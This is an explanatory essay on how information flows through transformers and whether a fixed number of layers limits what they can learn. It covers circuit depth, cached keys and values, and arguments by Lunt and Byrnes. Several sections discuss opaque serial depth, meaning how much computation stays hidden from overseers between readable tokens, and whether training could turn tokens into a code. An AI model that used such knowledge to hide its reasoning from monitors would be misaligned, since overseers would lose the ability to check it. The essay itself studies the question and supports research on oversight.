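# Whether information flow at inference limits what gradient-trained networks can learn

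## How information moves through a transformer, and what training can change

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The design dates from 2017 and, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is now the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The network produces each token in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed stack of layers. It then appends the token to the text and runs again.

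Many tasks consist of steps that depend on one another. For example, finding the birthplace of a novel's author requires identifying the author first. To answer in a single forward pass, a network must identify the author early enough for the remaining layers to use the result. Whether it can do so depends on its information flow, meaning which intermediate results reach which parts of the network while it computes an answer. Some researchers argue that the layers limit what such a network can learn, because their number is fixed and they run in one direction. Evaluating that claim requires knowing how the network is wired and which parts of the wiring training can change.

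### The grid of positions and layers

Picture a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. The text runs from left to right and the computation from bottom to top. At the foot of each column stands the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. Each layer then adds something to that vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token i at layer n, leaving out some details, as

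h(i, n) = h(i, n−1) + a(i, n) + f(i, n)

where h is the vector, a is the output of the layer's attention and f is the output of its feed-forward block. A layer can only add, though what it adds may cancel something already there. Researchers call the running sum in each column the residual stream, a view that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer the network turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one.

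The feed-forward block works within a single column, computing something new from the vector at one position. Attention moves information between columns. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. In each head, the current position produces a query, and every position up to and including the current one produces a key and a value. The match between query and key gives each position a weight, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the current column. So the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, and the values determine what the head copies. A head typically uses only a small part of the vector, so different heads can pass different information through the same column.

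The keys and values of a past token never change, because nothing to its right can affect them. The model therefore computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. When a new token arrives, the model runs only one new column, which uses attention to read what earlier columns stored. The cache has an entry for every layer at every position, but each layer can read only its own entries. For example, the model computes the entries for layer 10 from the residual stream after layer 9, and only layer 10 reads them.

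### The rule of direction

It follows that layer n at a later token can read what layer n−1 produced at every earlier token, and nothing deeper. For a network of three layers, this is what layer 2 at the third token has access to:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |
| Layer 2 | out of reach | out of reach | (the reading layer) |
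| Layer 1 | readable | readable | readable |
| Embedding | through layer 1 | through layer 1 | through layer 1 |

In a standard transformer, a layer can use past representations only from lower layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) contrasted this restriction with a modified design in which a layer could use past representations from any depth. Because every read in the standard design moves information up at least one layer, a 30-layer network allows at most 30 reads in sequence, however long the prompt is.

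Information at the top of a column can return to the lower layers only through the sampled token. The top of the column determines that token, and the token's embedding enters at the bottom of the next column, where every layer can use it. If a model writes down the name of the novel's author, it can then use the name from the first layer onwards. Intermediate steps that a model writes out and reads back in this way are called its chain of thought.

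Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put the capacity of the route from deep layers back to shallow ones at the logarithm (base 2) of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A vector of a thousand 16-bit numbers takes up 16,000 bits, so most of what the deep layers compute never gets back to the shallow ones. In every later column, layers 21 and above can still read a result that appears at layer 20, but a lower layer can use it only if the model computes it again at a shallower depth.

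Transformers are built this way mostly to make training fast. The training text already contains all its tokens, so the computer can process every column at the same time. A connection from the top of one column to the bottom of the next would force the columns to run one after another. Tirosh and colleagues treat that loss of parallelism as the main obstacle to feeding results from deep layers back into earlier ones, and they designed their method to address it.

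### What gradient descent changes

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it forms queries, keys and values and what its feed-forward blocks compute. Training usually starts with random weights. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and a loss measures its error by summing, over positions, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation, a backward sweep through the network, then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, and repeats this over many batches. Training thus determines which positions a head draws on and what it copies from them, but it leaves the architecture fixed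 and cannot add a layer or a downward connection. The backward sweep does carry information from late layers to early ones, but only to adjust the weights, and it plays no part when the trained network answers a question.

### Serial depth and opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth, a notion from complexity theory, to measure how much step-by-step work fits into one pass. They object to the obvious measure, the number of layers, because nobody has fixed what a layer is. For example, it is unclear whether a normalization step should count as a layer, or whether attention should count for more than a plain linear map.

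The idea is to rewrite the whole network as a circuit of elementary steps. A step may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or it may apply a function to a single number. The length of the longest path from input to output is the depth of the circuit. The serial depth of the network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

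Depth(f) = minimum over circuits C of (maximum over paths P in C of the length of P)

The circuits must also be reasonably small (polynomial in the number of weights), because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would qualify. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so researchers present a circuit that works and report its depth as an upper bound.

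Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy case with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output.

- The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies its activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs (two rounds) and applies its activation function, which takes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3.

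The total is 9 for what most people would call a three-layer network. Much of the difference comes from sums, because adding k numbers two at a time takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up. In a real model, the sums in the layers have thousands of terms.

A full-sized model performs far more sequential steps than it has layers. Google's open model Gemma 4 26B A4B has 30 decoder layers, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound of 21,235 elementary steps for it at a sequence length of 256k tokens, or roughly 700 per layer. That number is too high, though it is hard to say by how much. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. The software used for the estimate counts the sorting of tokens by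 expert, which the model later reverses and which adds no real serial depth. The estimate for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which does no such sorting, is only 13,750. The software's estimates for the earlier Gemma 3 models were also about 28% higher than hand calculations. Even after a heavy discount, a pass involves far more than 30 sequential operations.

A model that writes a long chain of thought runs many forward passes, and its total serial depth grows with every token. Oversight depends more on how much of that work happens out of sight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the computation as readable and define opaque serial depth as the greatest serial depth between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer every written token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass at full context length. It grows in proportion to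 L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the vectors, so context length has little effect. For Gemma 3 1B, an earlier and smaller model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, which means that doubling the number of tokens adds eight steps.

A model's opaque serial depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a block of tokens all at once and refines it over as many as 48 rounds, passing both vectors and tokens from each round to the next. Engels and colleagues give it an opaque serial depth of at most 608,016 if those vectors count as opaque and 23,571 if they count as readable.

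*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reduces this room for judgement. It counts a point as readable only if the point outputs tokens whose meanings come from pre-training on human-understandable material, and if later training has not turned those tokens into a code for something else. It also allows each elementary step to be any function of two 32-bit numbers. With this change and some tighter counting, its bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, compared with 4,490 from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

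None of these figures counts thoughts. An elementary step may be a single addition, and a model with 2,000 of them in a row can't carry out 2,000 steps of an argument. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues approximate the depth as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the vector width, S is the sequence length and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and 32,768 tokens, that comes to 26 × 76 = 1,976, close to their detailed count. The number of layers multiplies everything else, and across open-weight models they find that depth and layer count correlate strongly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an outlier for a dull reason: it runs a repetitive normalization routine twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps but handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. The authors call this a flaw in their definition, and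 they're right to. For comparing ordinary transformers with each other, then, layer count does quite well. Circuit depth is more useful when the architectures differ, for instance when a model loops through the same layers several times before it writes a token.

### Probes and activation patching

The wiring determines what information can flow where. To find out what does flow in a trained network, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes during a pass.

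A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations at one place in the grid. For example, they might record the vectors at layer 12 for thousands of chess positions and train a probe to predict from them whether a given square is occupied. If the probe does well on new chess positions, the information is present at layer 12 in an easily extracted form, but later layers may not use it.

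A high probe score also doesn't establish that the network computed the answer. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a small looped transformer on a task whose input leaked information about the reward, then trained probes at every loop depth. The probes all scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is chance, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input embedding alone. The answer was already present in the input. Without such controls, a high probe score is weak evidence of computation. A low score is ambiguous too, since the network may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

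Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as a procedure of three runs. Suppose that in the first run a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and researchers save its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In the third, they use the Colosseum sentence again but replace one activation with the saved one from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried the landmark's identity and the rest of the network used it. Researchers can trace the route the information took by repeating the swap across layers and positions.

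A successful patch doesn't show how the network computed the activation. An unsuccessful one is weak evidence, because a second component may carry the same information and make up for the swap. Patching may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Researchers sometimes do this deliberately, for example by copying an activation from a late layer into an earlier one, which creates a connection the network doesn't have, to see whether the answer improves.

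### Expressible, learnable, affordable

A claim that some task is too hard for a transformer can mean several things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The first question is whether the task is expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights makes the network compute it. One explicit construction is enough to show that it is, but showing that it isn't requires a proof that covers every possible setting. Such proofs usually concern inputs that grow without limit, so they may not rule out computing the task at the input lengths that matter in practice.

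A task is learnable if gradient descent finds suitable weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. Even if such weights exist, training may not reach them from a random start. The form of the training data matters a lot. A network may fail under end-to-end training, where it gets only questions and final answers, but succeed under intermediate supervision, where it also gets the correct steps in between. A failed training run therefore shows only that one training method failed with a particular amount of data and computation.

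Finally, learning the task has to be feasible with the available compute and data, which depends on how fast the required number of layers, examples and training steps grows as the task gets longer. If doubling the task's length requires one more layer, ordinary scaling can keep up for a long time. But if each step added to the task doubles the data needed for training, twenty more steps multiply that data by about a million.

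## Two arguments that a fixed number of layers is a limit

Taylor Lunt and Steven Byrnes have recently argued from this wiring that language models will fail at the most valuable kinds of thinking. Lunt, a programmer, argues in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) that language models have too few layers, and too little feedback between layers, to come up with new ideas. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a network with frozen weights can't do the work of a learner whose weights keep changing. Byrnes had made an earlier version of the general argument in 2020, and a blogger who writes as porby made another in 2022.

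### Ninety-six layers and 111 steps

Lunt divides thinking into shallow and deep. Shallow thinking covers recall and any step-by-step processing, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking produces new and useful connections, such as a clever joke or a scientific idea, and people mostly do it without knowing how. He thinks language models have improved a lot at shallow thinking and hardly at all at deep thinking. His evidence is his own experience of programming with them, and he says he is guessing. He also gives an argument from the architecture that doesn't depend on his experience.

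His example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has 96 layers and is 49,152 units wide at its widest point, inside the feed-forward blocks. He infers that it can't solve a problem of more than 96 steps within a single token. It may manage "23 + 15 =", but he thinks it could only give the stopping time of 27 in the Collatz conjecture if it had memorized the answer.

The Collatz rule takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The stopping time is the number of steps it takes to reach 1. From 27, the sequence starts 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, climbs to 9,232, and reaches 1 after 111 steps. No known formula gives the count without running the sequence. At first glance, then, the model has to do 111 steps in a row with only 96 layers.

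However, a layer is not a step. By Lunt's own account each layer performs a few operations, and a network may also be able to skip ahead. Call it one round when the rule halves a number, after first tripling it and adding one if it was odd. Write the starting number as 4a + b, where b is the remainder after division by 4. Two rounds then always give one of four results:

| Remainder b | Number after two rounds |
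|---|---|
| 0 | a |
| 1 | 3a + 1 |
| 2 | 3a + 2 |
| 3 | 9a + 8 |

For example, 27 is 4 × 6 + 3, so two rounds take it to 9 × 6 + 8 = 62, which is four ordinary steps later. A table with 1,024 rows can cover ten rounds. The path from 27 takes 70 rounds, so seven lookups in that table are enough, which leaves about 13 layers for each lookup and its multiplication. A feed-forward block with 49,152 units has room for such a table. The width that Lunt complains about can therefore make up for some of the missing depth.

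This doesn't remove the limit in general, because longer sequences need more lookups or a larger table, and the table doubles in size with every extra round it covers. There is also little reason to think gradient descent would find the scheme from ordinary text, where working out Collatz sequences internally rarely improves a model's predictions. But the scheme does show that comparing the number of steps in a problem with the number of layers proves very little, because the relevant number is the fewest steps that could reach the answer, and nobody knows it for most interesting problems. The existing proofs cover particular kinds of serial problem, such as tracking a changing state.

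Lunt also thinks the width is harmful. A very wide network can memorize patterns instead of forming general concepts, so it may hold one version of "correlation is not causation" for psychology and a separate one for testing software. He thinks this makes it hard to connect distant ideas. He presents no measurements, but the wiring is a reason to expect some duplication. If the weights for an operation sit in layer 40, the network can't apply them to a result that first appears in layer 60. It has to learn the operation again at that depth, and the second copy needs its own training signal.

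His other complaint about the architecture is that a forward pass can't backtrack. People working on a hard problem follow one path, notice that it leads nowhere and return to an earlier point. A forward pass only moves upwards through the layers. A network can partly make up for this by holding several candidates in its vectors at once and discarding the bad ones in later layers. That works when there are few candidates, but in a search where each choice opens up several more, the number of candidates grows exponentially and the vectors run out of room.

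### What carries over to the next token

Lunt asks readers to imagine solving a deep problem while losing all memory of it every ten seconds, including any half-formed sense of which paths looked promising. Just before each loss they write down one word, and afterward they start again with only the words on the page. He says language models work this way, because he believes their working memory disappears after every token.

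The argument is wrong about the memory, because the key-value cache keeps results from every layer at every earlier token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each per token, so the cache holds about 2.4 million numbers for every token. Lunt says that a non-verbal memory passed between tokens would still lose information unless it were about as large as the model's whole intermediate state. The cache is already roughly that large.

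The real restriction is that only later layers can use a stored result. If the model computes by layer 70 that an approach leads nowhere, the first 70 layers can't use that conclusion at the next token and may repeat the same work. The analogy would be more accurate if the person could keep detailed notes from every ten-second stretch, but couldn't read a note until they reached the point in a later stretch at which they had written it. The problem is then repeated work, not lost information. That is a much weaker objection than the one Lunt started with, though repeating 70 layers of work at every token is still a substantial inefficiency.

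Chain of thought removes much of the restriction. Lunt calls it a hack that adds some artificial reflexivity, and thinks it is far from how people reason. In his follow-up post, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, however, he describes how a language model could learn chess from scratch by writing. It would play games against itself move by move in its notes, record what it had learned after each one, and continue until it played well. He concedes that "any problem is in theory solvable this way," and credits a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo with a similar explanation. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid AI progress that Lunt was criticizing.

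The scenario also gives a different answer to the layer argument, which is that developers can change the architecture. It forecast that models would start passing vectors as well as words from one step to the next in March 2027. Lunt agrees that this kind of recurrence would help, but replies that recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run, because their steps can't run in parallel. Tirosh and colleagues designed their method to overcome this obstacle.

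After these concessions, the number of layers limits what a model can do before it writes something down, but not what it can eventually work out. The remaining argument is about how much computation that takes.

### The price of a new insight

For that part of the argument, Lunt uses the example of chess, which has at least 10^120 possible games, or about 10^40 without obvious blunders. Nobody can search through all of them, so players rely on patterns that rule out most moves. Finding such a pattern takes much more work than using it. In the follow-up post, "deep thinking" means finding a pattern and "shallow thinking" means using one.

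He uses AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go without human examples, to estimate how much more computation training takes than running the trained network. The program trained by playing millions of games against itself over three days. He estimates that this took 10 to 100 billion times as much computation as playing one game with the finished program. He thinks the training algorithm discovers new patterns and the trained network stores the ones already found. If so, a machine that can make discoveries on any problem would have to do something like training every time it thinks, and running it would take computation on the scale of training.

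He estimates, as a "very rough guess", that GPT-4.5 fell short of the necessary computing power by a factor of at least a million. *AI 2027* projected that the computing power available to AI would grow 2.25 times a year. At that rate a millionfold increase takes

log(1,000,000) / log(2.25) ≈ 17 years

and he adds that the field would also need new algorithms. The arithmetic is fine, but everything depends on the million. If the shortfall is only a thousandfold, the wait is about eight and a half years. If it is ten billion, the bottom of the range he gives for AlphaGo Zero, the wait is 28 years. He doesn't derive his figure from the Go numbers or from anything else.

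A more serious problem with the comparison is that AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so its training included learning everything it knew about Go. Someone who already plays well needs far less work to find a single new idea. Lunt's own example is the Berlin Defence, a chess opening that became popular after Garry Kasparov faced it in the world championship match of 2000. The players who prepared it already knew chess. Language models also start with many human patterns, so the relevant measure is how much work it takes to add one more. That could still be a lot in some fields, as Lunt points out, because experiments on the human body or the economy take much longer than simulated board games. But slow experiments hold back any researcher, whatever the architecture.

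The estimate also has little to do with layers. A million times more hardware, spent on wider layers or more copies of the model, wouldn't let a single pass perform more steps in sequence. A longer chain of thought would let the model perform more sequential steps on existing hardware. So Lunt has two separate arguments. His argument about architecture is weaker than he thought, and his argument about hardware rests on a number he admitted making up.

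### A frozen network and a learner that changes

Byrnes also bases his argument on learning during use, but he is more careful about what a frozen network would have to do. He starts with systems that keep learning: the deep Q-network of 2013, which learned to play Atari games; AlphaZero, which learned board games from self-play; and the human brain. All of them have rules for changing their weights permanently as they go. They can start knowing nothing and become experts, build new knowledge on old, and find strategies that nobody has shown them.

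Now suppose that a deep Q-network learns the Atari game Breakout, starting with random weights and improving over a million iterations, and that researchers train a transformer to predict the Q-network's next move as it learns. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play by generating the moves it predicts are most likely. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of playing far better than the Q-network ever did in the training data.

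Byrnes grants that a perfect imitator could do it. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program and needs unlimited computing power, would find the learning algorithm and keep running it. A trained transformer is limited to the functions that a transformer can compute. The Q-network improved by changing its weights millions of times, and each change depended on the ones before. The transformer has to reproduce the effect of all those changes with fixed weights, using only the activations it computes while it plays. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run code that actually changes the weights. He adds that replacing one forward pass with 10,000 passes and a chain of thought does not change the argument.

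Byrnes's human example is Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate Joe before or after that month. He denies that it can imitate the learning itself, at least in a way that would carry over to someone spending years building a field that doesn't appear in the training data.

He says he isn't arguing that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether developers can build a system that gathers new data and repeatedly runs gradient descent on it. Such a system would count as a real learner by his definition, because something outside the frozen network would be updating the weights.

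### Cached tokens as temporary weights

The obvious reply is that a transformer does have something that changes as it runs, namely the cache. Under a simplifying assumption it behaves exactly like a set of weights. Suppose an attention head multiplies each stored value v by the plain match between its key k and the current query q, without the usual normalization. Its output is

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = Wq

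where W is a matrix made up of one term for each earlier token. When a new token arrives, it adds a term and so changes W. A gradient descent step on a simple linear model does the same kind of thing. Starting from zero, one step on examples with inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ produces the weights η Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, where η is the step size. If the keys are the inputs and the values are the outputs, attention has carried out one step of learning.

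The second step is harder because it requires the errors that remain after the first. Those are available only after the first attention layer has finished, so the second step has to take place in the next layer. One commenter on Byrnes's post stated the general rule that a transformer with D layers can carry out only on the order of D steps of gradient descent, no matter how long its context is. The commenter blamed the architecture rather than imitation, since no training method could give the network more sequential steps than its layers allow. Byrnes cites 2022 work by von Oswald and colleagues as evidence that processing in context can imitate a small number of weight updates.

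A few dozen steps are far fewer than millions, but a network doesn't have to copy a learner's steps to reach the same result. In the linear case, the best weights have an exact formula, and solving it directly can take far fewer sequential operations than gradient descent. As with the Collatz question, the answer depends on whether there is a shortcut. Byrnes is betting that nobody could find one in practice for open-ended learning. That is plausible, since it is hard to see how to skip a million steps when each depends on what the learner discovered in the previous one, but some commenters didn't see why he was so sure.

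The bound of D steps applies only until the model samples a token. If the model writes down what it has learned so far, the next pass can start from there, and the number of passes has no fixed limit. A commenter who accepted this still thought that compressing experience into text would be too slow to be practical. The bottleneck is severe, because a learner with a billion weights adjusts all of them at every update, while a written token carries about 17 bits. Whether that matters depends on how much of an update is worth keeping. A chess player who writes "never trade the queen early" discards nearly everything about the games that taught the lesson, but may keep the useful part.

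Another commenter imagined a recurrent network with an internal state large enough to stand in for the weights of a big model. Byrnes agreed that a state of a billion numbers could in principle serve as a billion weights, with each run of the network acting as one update. But he doesn't believe training would ever find such a network, or that anyone could run it without wasting many orders of magnitude of computation. His claim is therefore an empirical one about training and efficiency, which a theorem about depth can't settle.

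A commenter suggested that reinforcement learning could produce continual learners, because as developers train models on longer tasks, models that learn something useful early in a task and apply it later will earn more reward. The suggestion is reasonable, since training on single short answers gives a model almost no reason to learn on the job. Byrnes rejects it, saying that his claim applies not just to imitation but to any attempt to train a network to be a continual learner, including reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. He gives the same reason as before, that a long learning process has to be run and can't be predicted.

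Byrnes has a low opinion of the experimental work on this question. One method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer (the student) on the recorded histories of a reinforcement learner (the teacher), in the hope that the student picks up the ability to learn. Byrnes proposes cutting off the recordings well before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student goes on to beat anything it was shown. A commenter, glazgogabgolab, thought one paper had already shown this, because one of its graphs had the student improving much faster than the teacher. The commenter later agreed that they had misread the graph. The student had probably trained on a longer recording, in which the teacher went on to do well, so it might have learned the game rather than how to learn. The same commenter pointed to OmniRL, a system that trains on large numbers of randomly generated tasks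 and then adapts to new ones of a different kind. OmniRL is closer to what Byrnes is asking for, but it didn't outperform good conventional learners on those new tasks.

Imitating a learner seems to work at a very small scale. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to copy a standard rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 rounds, and the network continued to learn sensibly up to round 100. It had little to keep track of, because the rule depends only on how often it has tried each machine and how well each has paid. The experiment was informal and written largely by an AI, and it doesn't show whether a network could imitate a learner with millions of weights. But it does rule out the simplest reading of Byrnes's slogan, that no frozen network can imitate any learning process beyond the length it trained on.

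### Unfamiliar games as a test

Both arguments are hard to test because, when a language model solves a difficult problem, a sceptic can always reply that it recombined things it had already learned. A commenter told Byrnes that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out a model doing eight hours of an expert's work, which involves navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that this isn't learning in his sense, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but if that reply is always available, the claim needs a test in which prior knowledge can't help.

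Lunt proposes a test in which a computer generates a new game at random, with 2^n possible states and two moves to choose from at each turn. The model receives the rules and a starting position, and has to say whether the first player can force the game into a winning state within T moves. Knowing chess, Go or another game from the same generator would not help. The rules need enough structure to produce patterns, because a completely random game has nothing to learn. He expects that AlphaGo Zero's training method would master such games and that language models would fail, and he saw no point in running the test because he thought the outcome was obvious.

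He should have tested people on the benchmark, if only to see how they do. An untrained person given the rules of a game with billions of states would probably fail too, and nobody would conclude that people are incapable of deep thinking. As designed, the benchmark compares a system that trains on the game for days with one that has just read the rules.

A commenter suggested an easier version: an annual tournament of three newly invented board games between language models and people who have never seen the games. The commenter expected GPT-3 and GPT-4 to be hopeless, and GPT-5 to make mostly legal moves but play worse than an average person. If all the models were equally bad, that would be evidence for Lunt's view. Lunt later ran a similar experiment and, while running it, realized that shallow thinking is an advantage in board games too. A model that looks two moves further ahead will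 beat one that doesn't, even if neither has had an original idea, so a tournament is a poor way to separate his two kinds of thinking.

Another commenter recommended ARC-AGI-3, which has since become the most informative public test of this kind. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

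On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second setup, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The gap between the two scores is arguably more relevant here than the rise since March, because the same model did far better when the surrounding software handled its accumulated experience differently. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn the games was apparently a problem with what the model could retrieve from its earlier experience.

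The results count against the claim that language models fail as soon as a task goes beyond their training data. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to learn new rules without any change to its weights, and the best models now do so most of the time. But the results don't refute Lunt or Byrnes outright. Developers may have trained recent models on similar games. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would beat a wide variety of video games it hadn't played before, and he evidently didn't believe this required deep thinking. Byrnes has said that models might well match what people can do in a minute, because people can't build many new concepts in that time either. Learning the rules of a small game is much closer to a minute of human learning than to a career.

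### A textbook in the context, or in the weights

Byrnes's own test case is a model given a giant textbook on a whole new field of science, unlike anything in its training data. The textbook is in the model's context, and its weights don't change. He says the model would "absolutely not" be able to understand the field, criticize it and extend it. He believes that a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, from seeing people use them properly many times during training. One could test this with an existing subject such as linear algebra, by removing all of it from a model's training text and then giving the trained model a textbook.

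The architecture gives this some support. Advanced concepts build on simpler ones: an eigenvector depends on the idea of a linear map, which depends on the idea of a vector. When a model has learned the subject in training, its early layers can fill in the meaning of "eigenvector" from their weights, leaving the later layers for the problem. When the subject is only in a textbook in the context, every pass must assemble the concept from the cached text, and each concept that builds on another may take up further layers. Writing gives limited help, because when the model writes "eigenvector", the word goes back in at the first layer, but the meaning that the deep layers assembled stays in those layers.

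How much this matters depends on how many levels of concepts build on one another and how many layers each level takes, and Byrnes doesn't estimate either. He offers the case as a thought experiment and doesn't report testing it. A proper test would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch. It would also be hard to keep linear algebra out of the training data, because matrices turn up throughout physics, statistics and programming. A small model might fail because it is small, so the experiment would need a control, an identical model that had learned linear algebra in the normal way. If the first model, given a textbook, did nearly as well as the control, that would count against Byrnes's argument.

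Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to replace a long document in the context with a smaller, trained cache. A model normally produces its cache by reading the text once. *Cartridges* instead uses gradient descent to adjust the stored keys and values directly, without changing the model's weights. The purpose is to save memory when many users ask about the same document, but the method also avoids the rule that information moves only upward through the layers. The layer 2 entries in an ordinary cache can contain only what layer 1 computed, but training adjusts the entries at every layer based on the error at the top of the network. A conclusion that would normally take 50 layers to reach can therefore, in principle, be stored where layer 2 can read it.

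Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, changes the weights themselves. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of adjusting a trained model with little compute. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin dimension is 8, B and A together contain about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Those numbers normally come from a training run, but in Doc-to-LoRA a second network reads the document and produces them at once. The commenter mishka, who brought up the paper, described this as guessing where the first few thousand steps of gradient descent would lead.

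If that description is right, it challenges Byrnes's view that the only practical way to learn the result of many update steps is to carry them out. However, a few thousand steps on one document are much easier to predict than millions of steps towards a new field, because the second network has seen the results for many similar documents. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they don't amount to real continual learning. Another commenter wondered whether much larger adapters might. A comparison of methods for learning over time found that context compression, which includes cartridges, made models more efficient but not substantially better at learning new tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which keeps changing the weights, adapted best when knowledge went out of date, but it was sensitive to noise in the reward.

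One participant had long agreed with Byrnes that learning in context isn't enough, but found that acting on this belief had made their forecasts worse. They now lean towards betting that small changes will be enough, such as periodically fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning. Byrnes doubts that a closed system of language models could get useful new concepts into its own weights that way. When someone pointed to a recent system that had made progress in mathematics, he replied that it relied on a proof checker to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

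## Tracking a changing state: what the wiring rules out

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. Someone swaps two cups at a time, a thousand times, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. Theorists like this task because it is very simple, yet they can argue that a fixed stack of layers limits, in principle, a network's ability to solve it. The same problem appears in ordinary text, for example in a program that swaps the values of five variables. Both are examples of what researchers call state tracking, the general problem of finding the final state from a starting state and a list of changes.

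A person follows the swaps one at a time. If each swap takes a layer, a transformer can't do that in a single pass, because there are more swaps than layers. It needs another method, and whether one exists depends on what shallow circuits can compute.

### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that solve them. The circuits here are made of logic gates, and each input length has its own circuit. Two classes matter for the cups:

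- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The circuits may get bigger as the input gets longer (polynomially), but not deeper. Each gate can read any number of inputs at once and computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT and reads at most two inputs.

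Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can replace a gate that reads many inputs. TC0 still includes multiplying, dividing and sorting whole numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0. In each layer, attention takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. A circuit can add up those numbers in a fixed number of rounds, however long the text is, because its gates read all their inputs at once. The feed-forward block processes each token position separately, so its depth doesn't grow with the text either. With a fixed number of layers, the total depth therefore stays fixed. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each activation grows only with the logarithm of the text length. Chiang later proved the same limit for much higher precision, so rounding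 isn't its source.

The five-cup task is NC1-complete, which means that it belongs to NC1 and that a very simple rewriting turns any other problem in NC1 into a list of swaps. Barrington proved this in 1986 by letting rearranged cups stand for "true" and cups in their original places stand for "false". Suppose A is a series of swaps that rearranges the cups only if one condition holds, and B does the same for a second condition. Barrington performs A, then B, then undoes A, then undoes B. If either condition fails, the swaps cancel out and the cups end up where they started. If both hold, the cups end up rearranged, provided that the order of A and B matters, so the full series computes AND.

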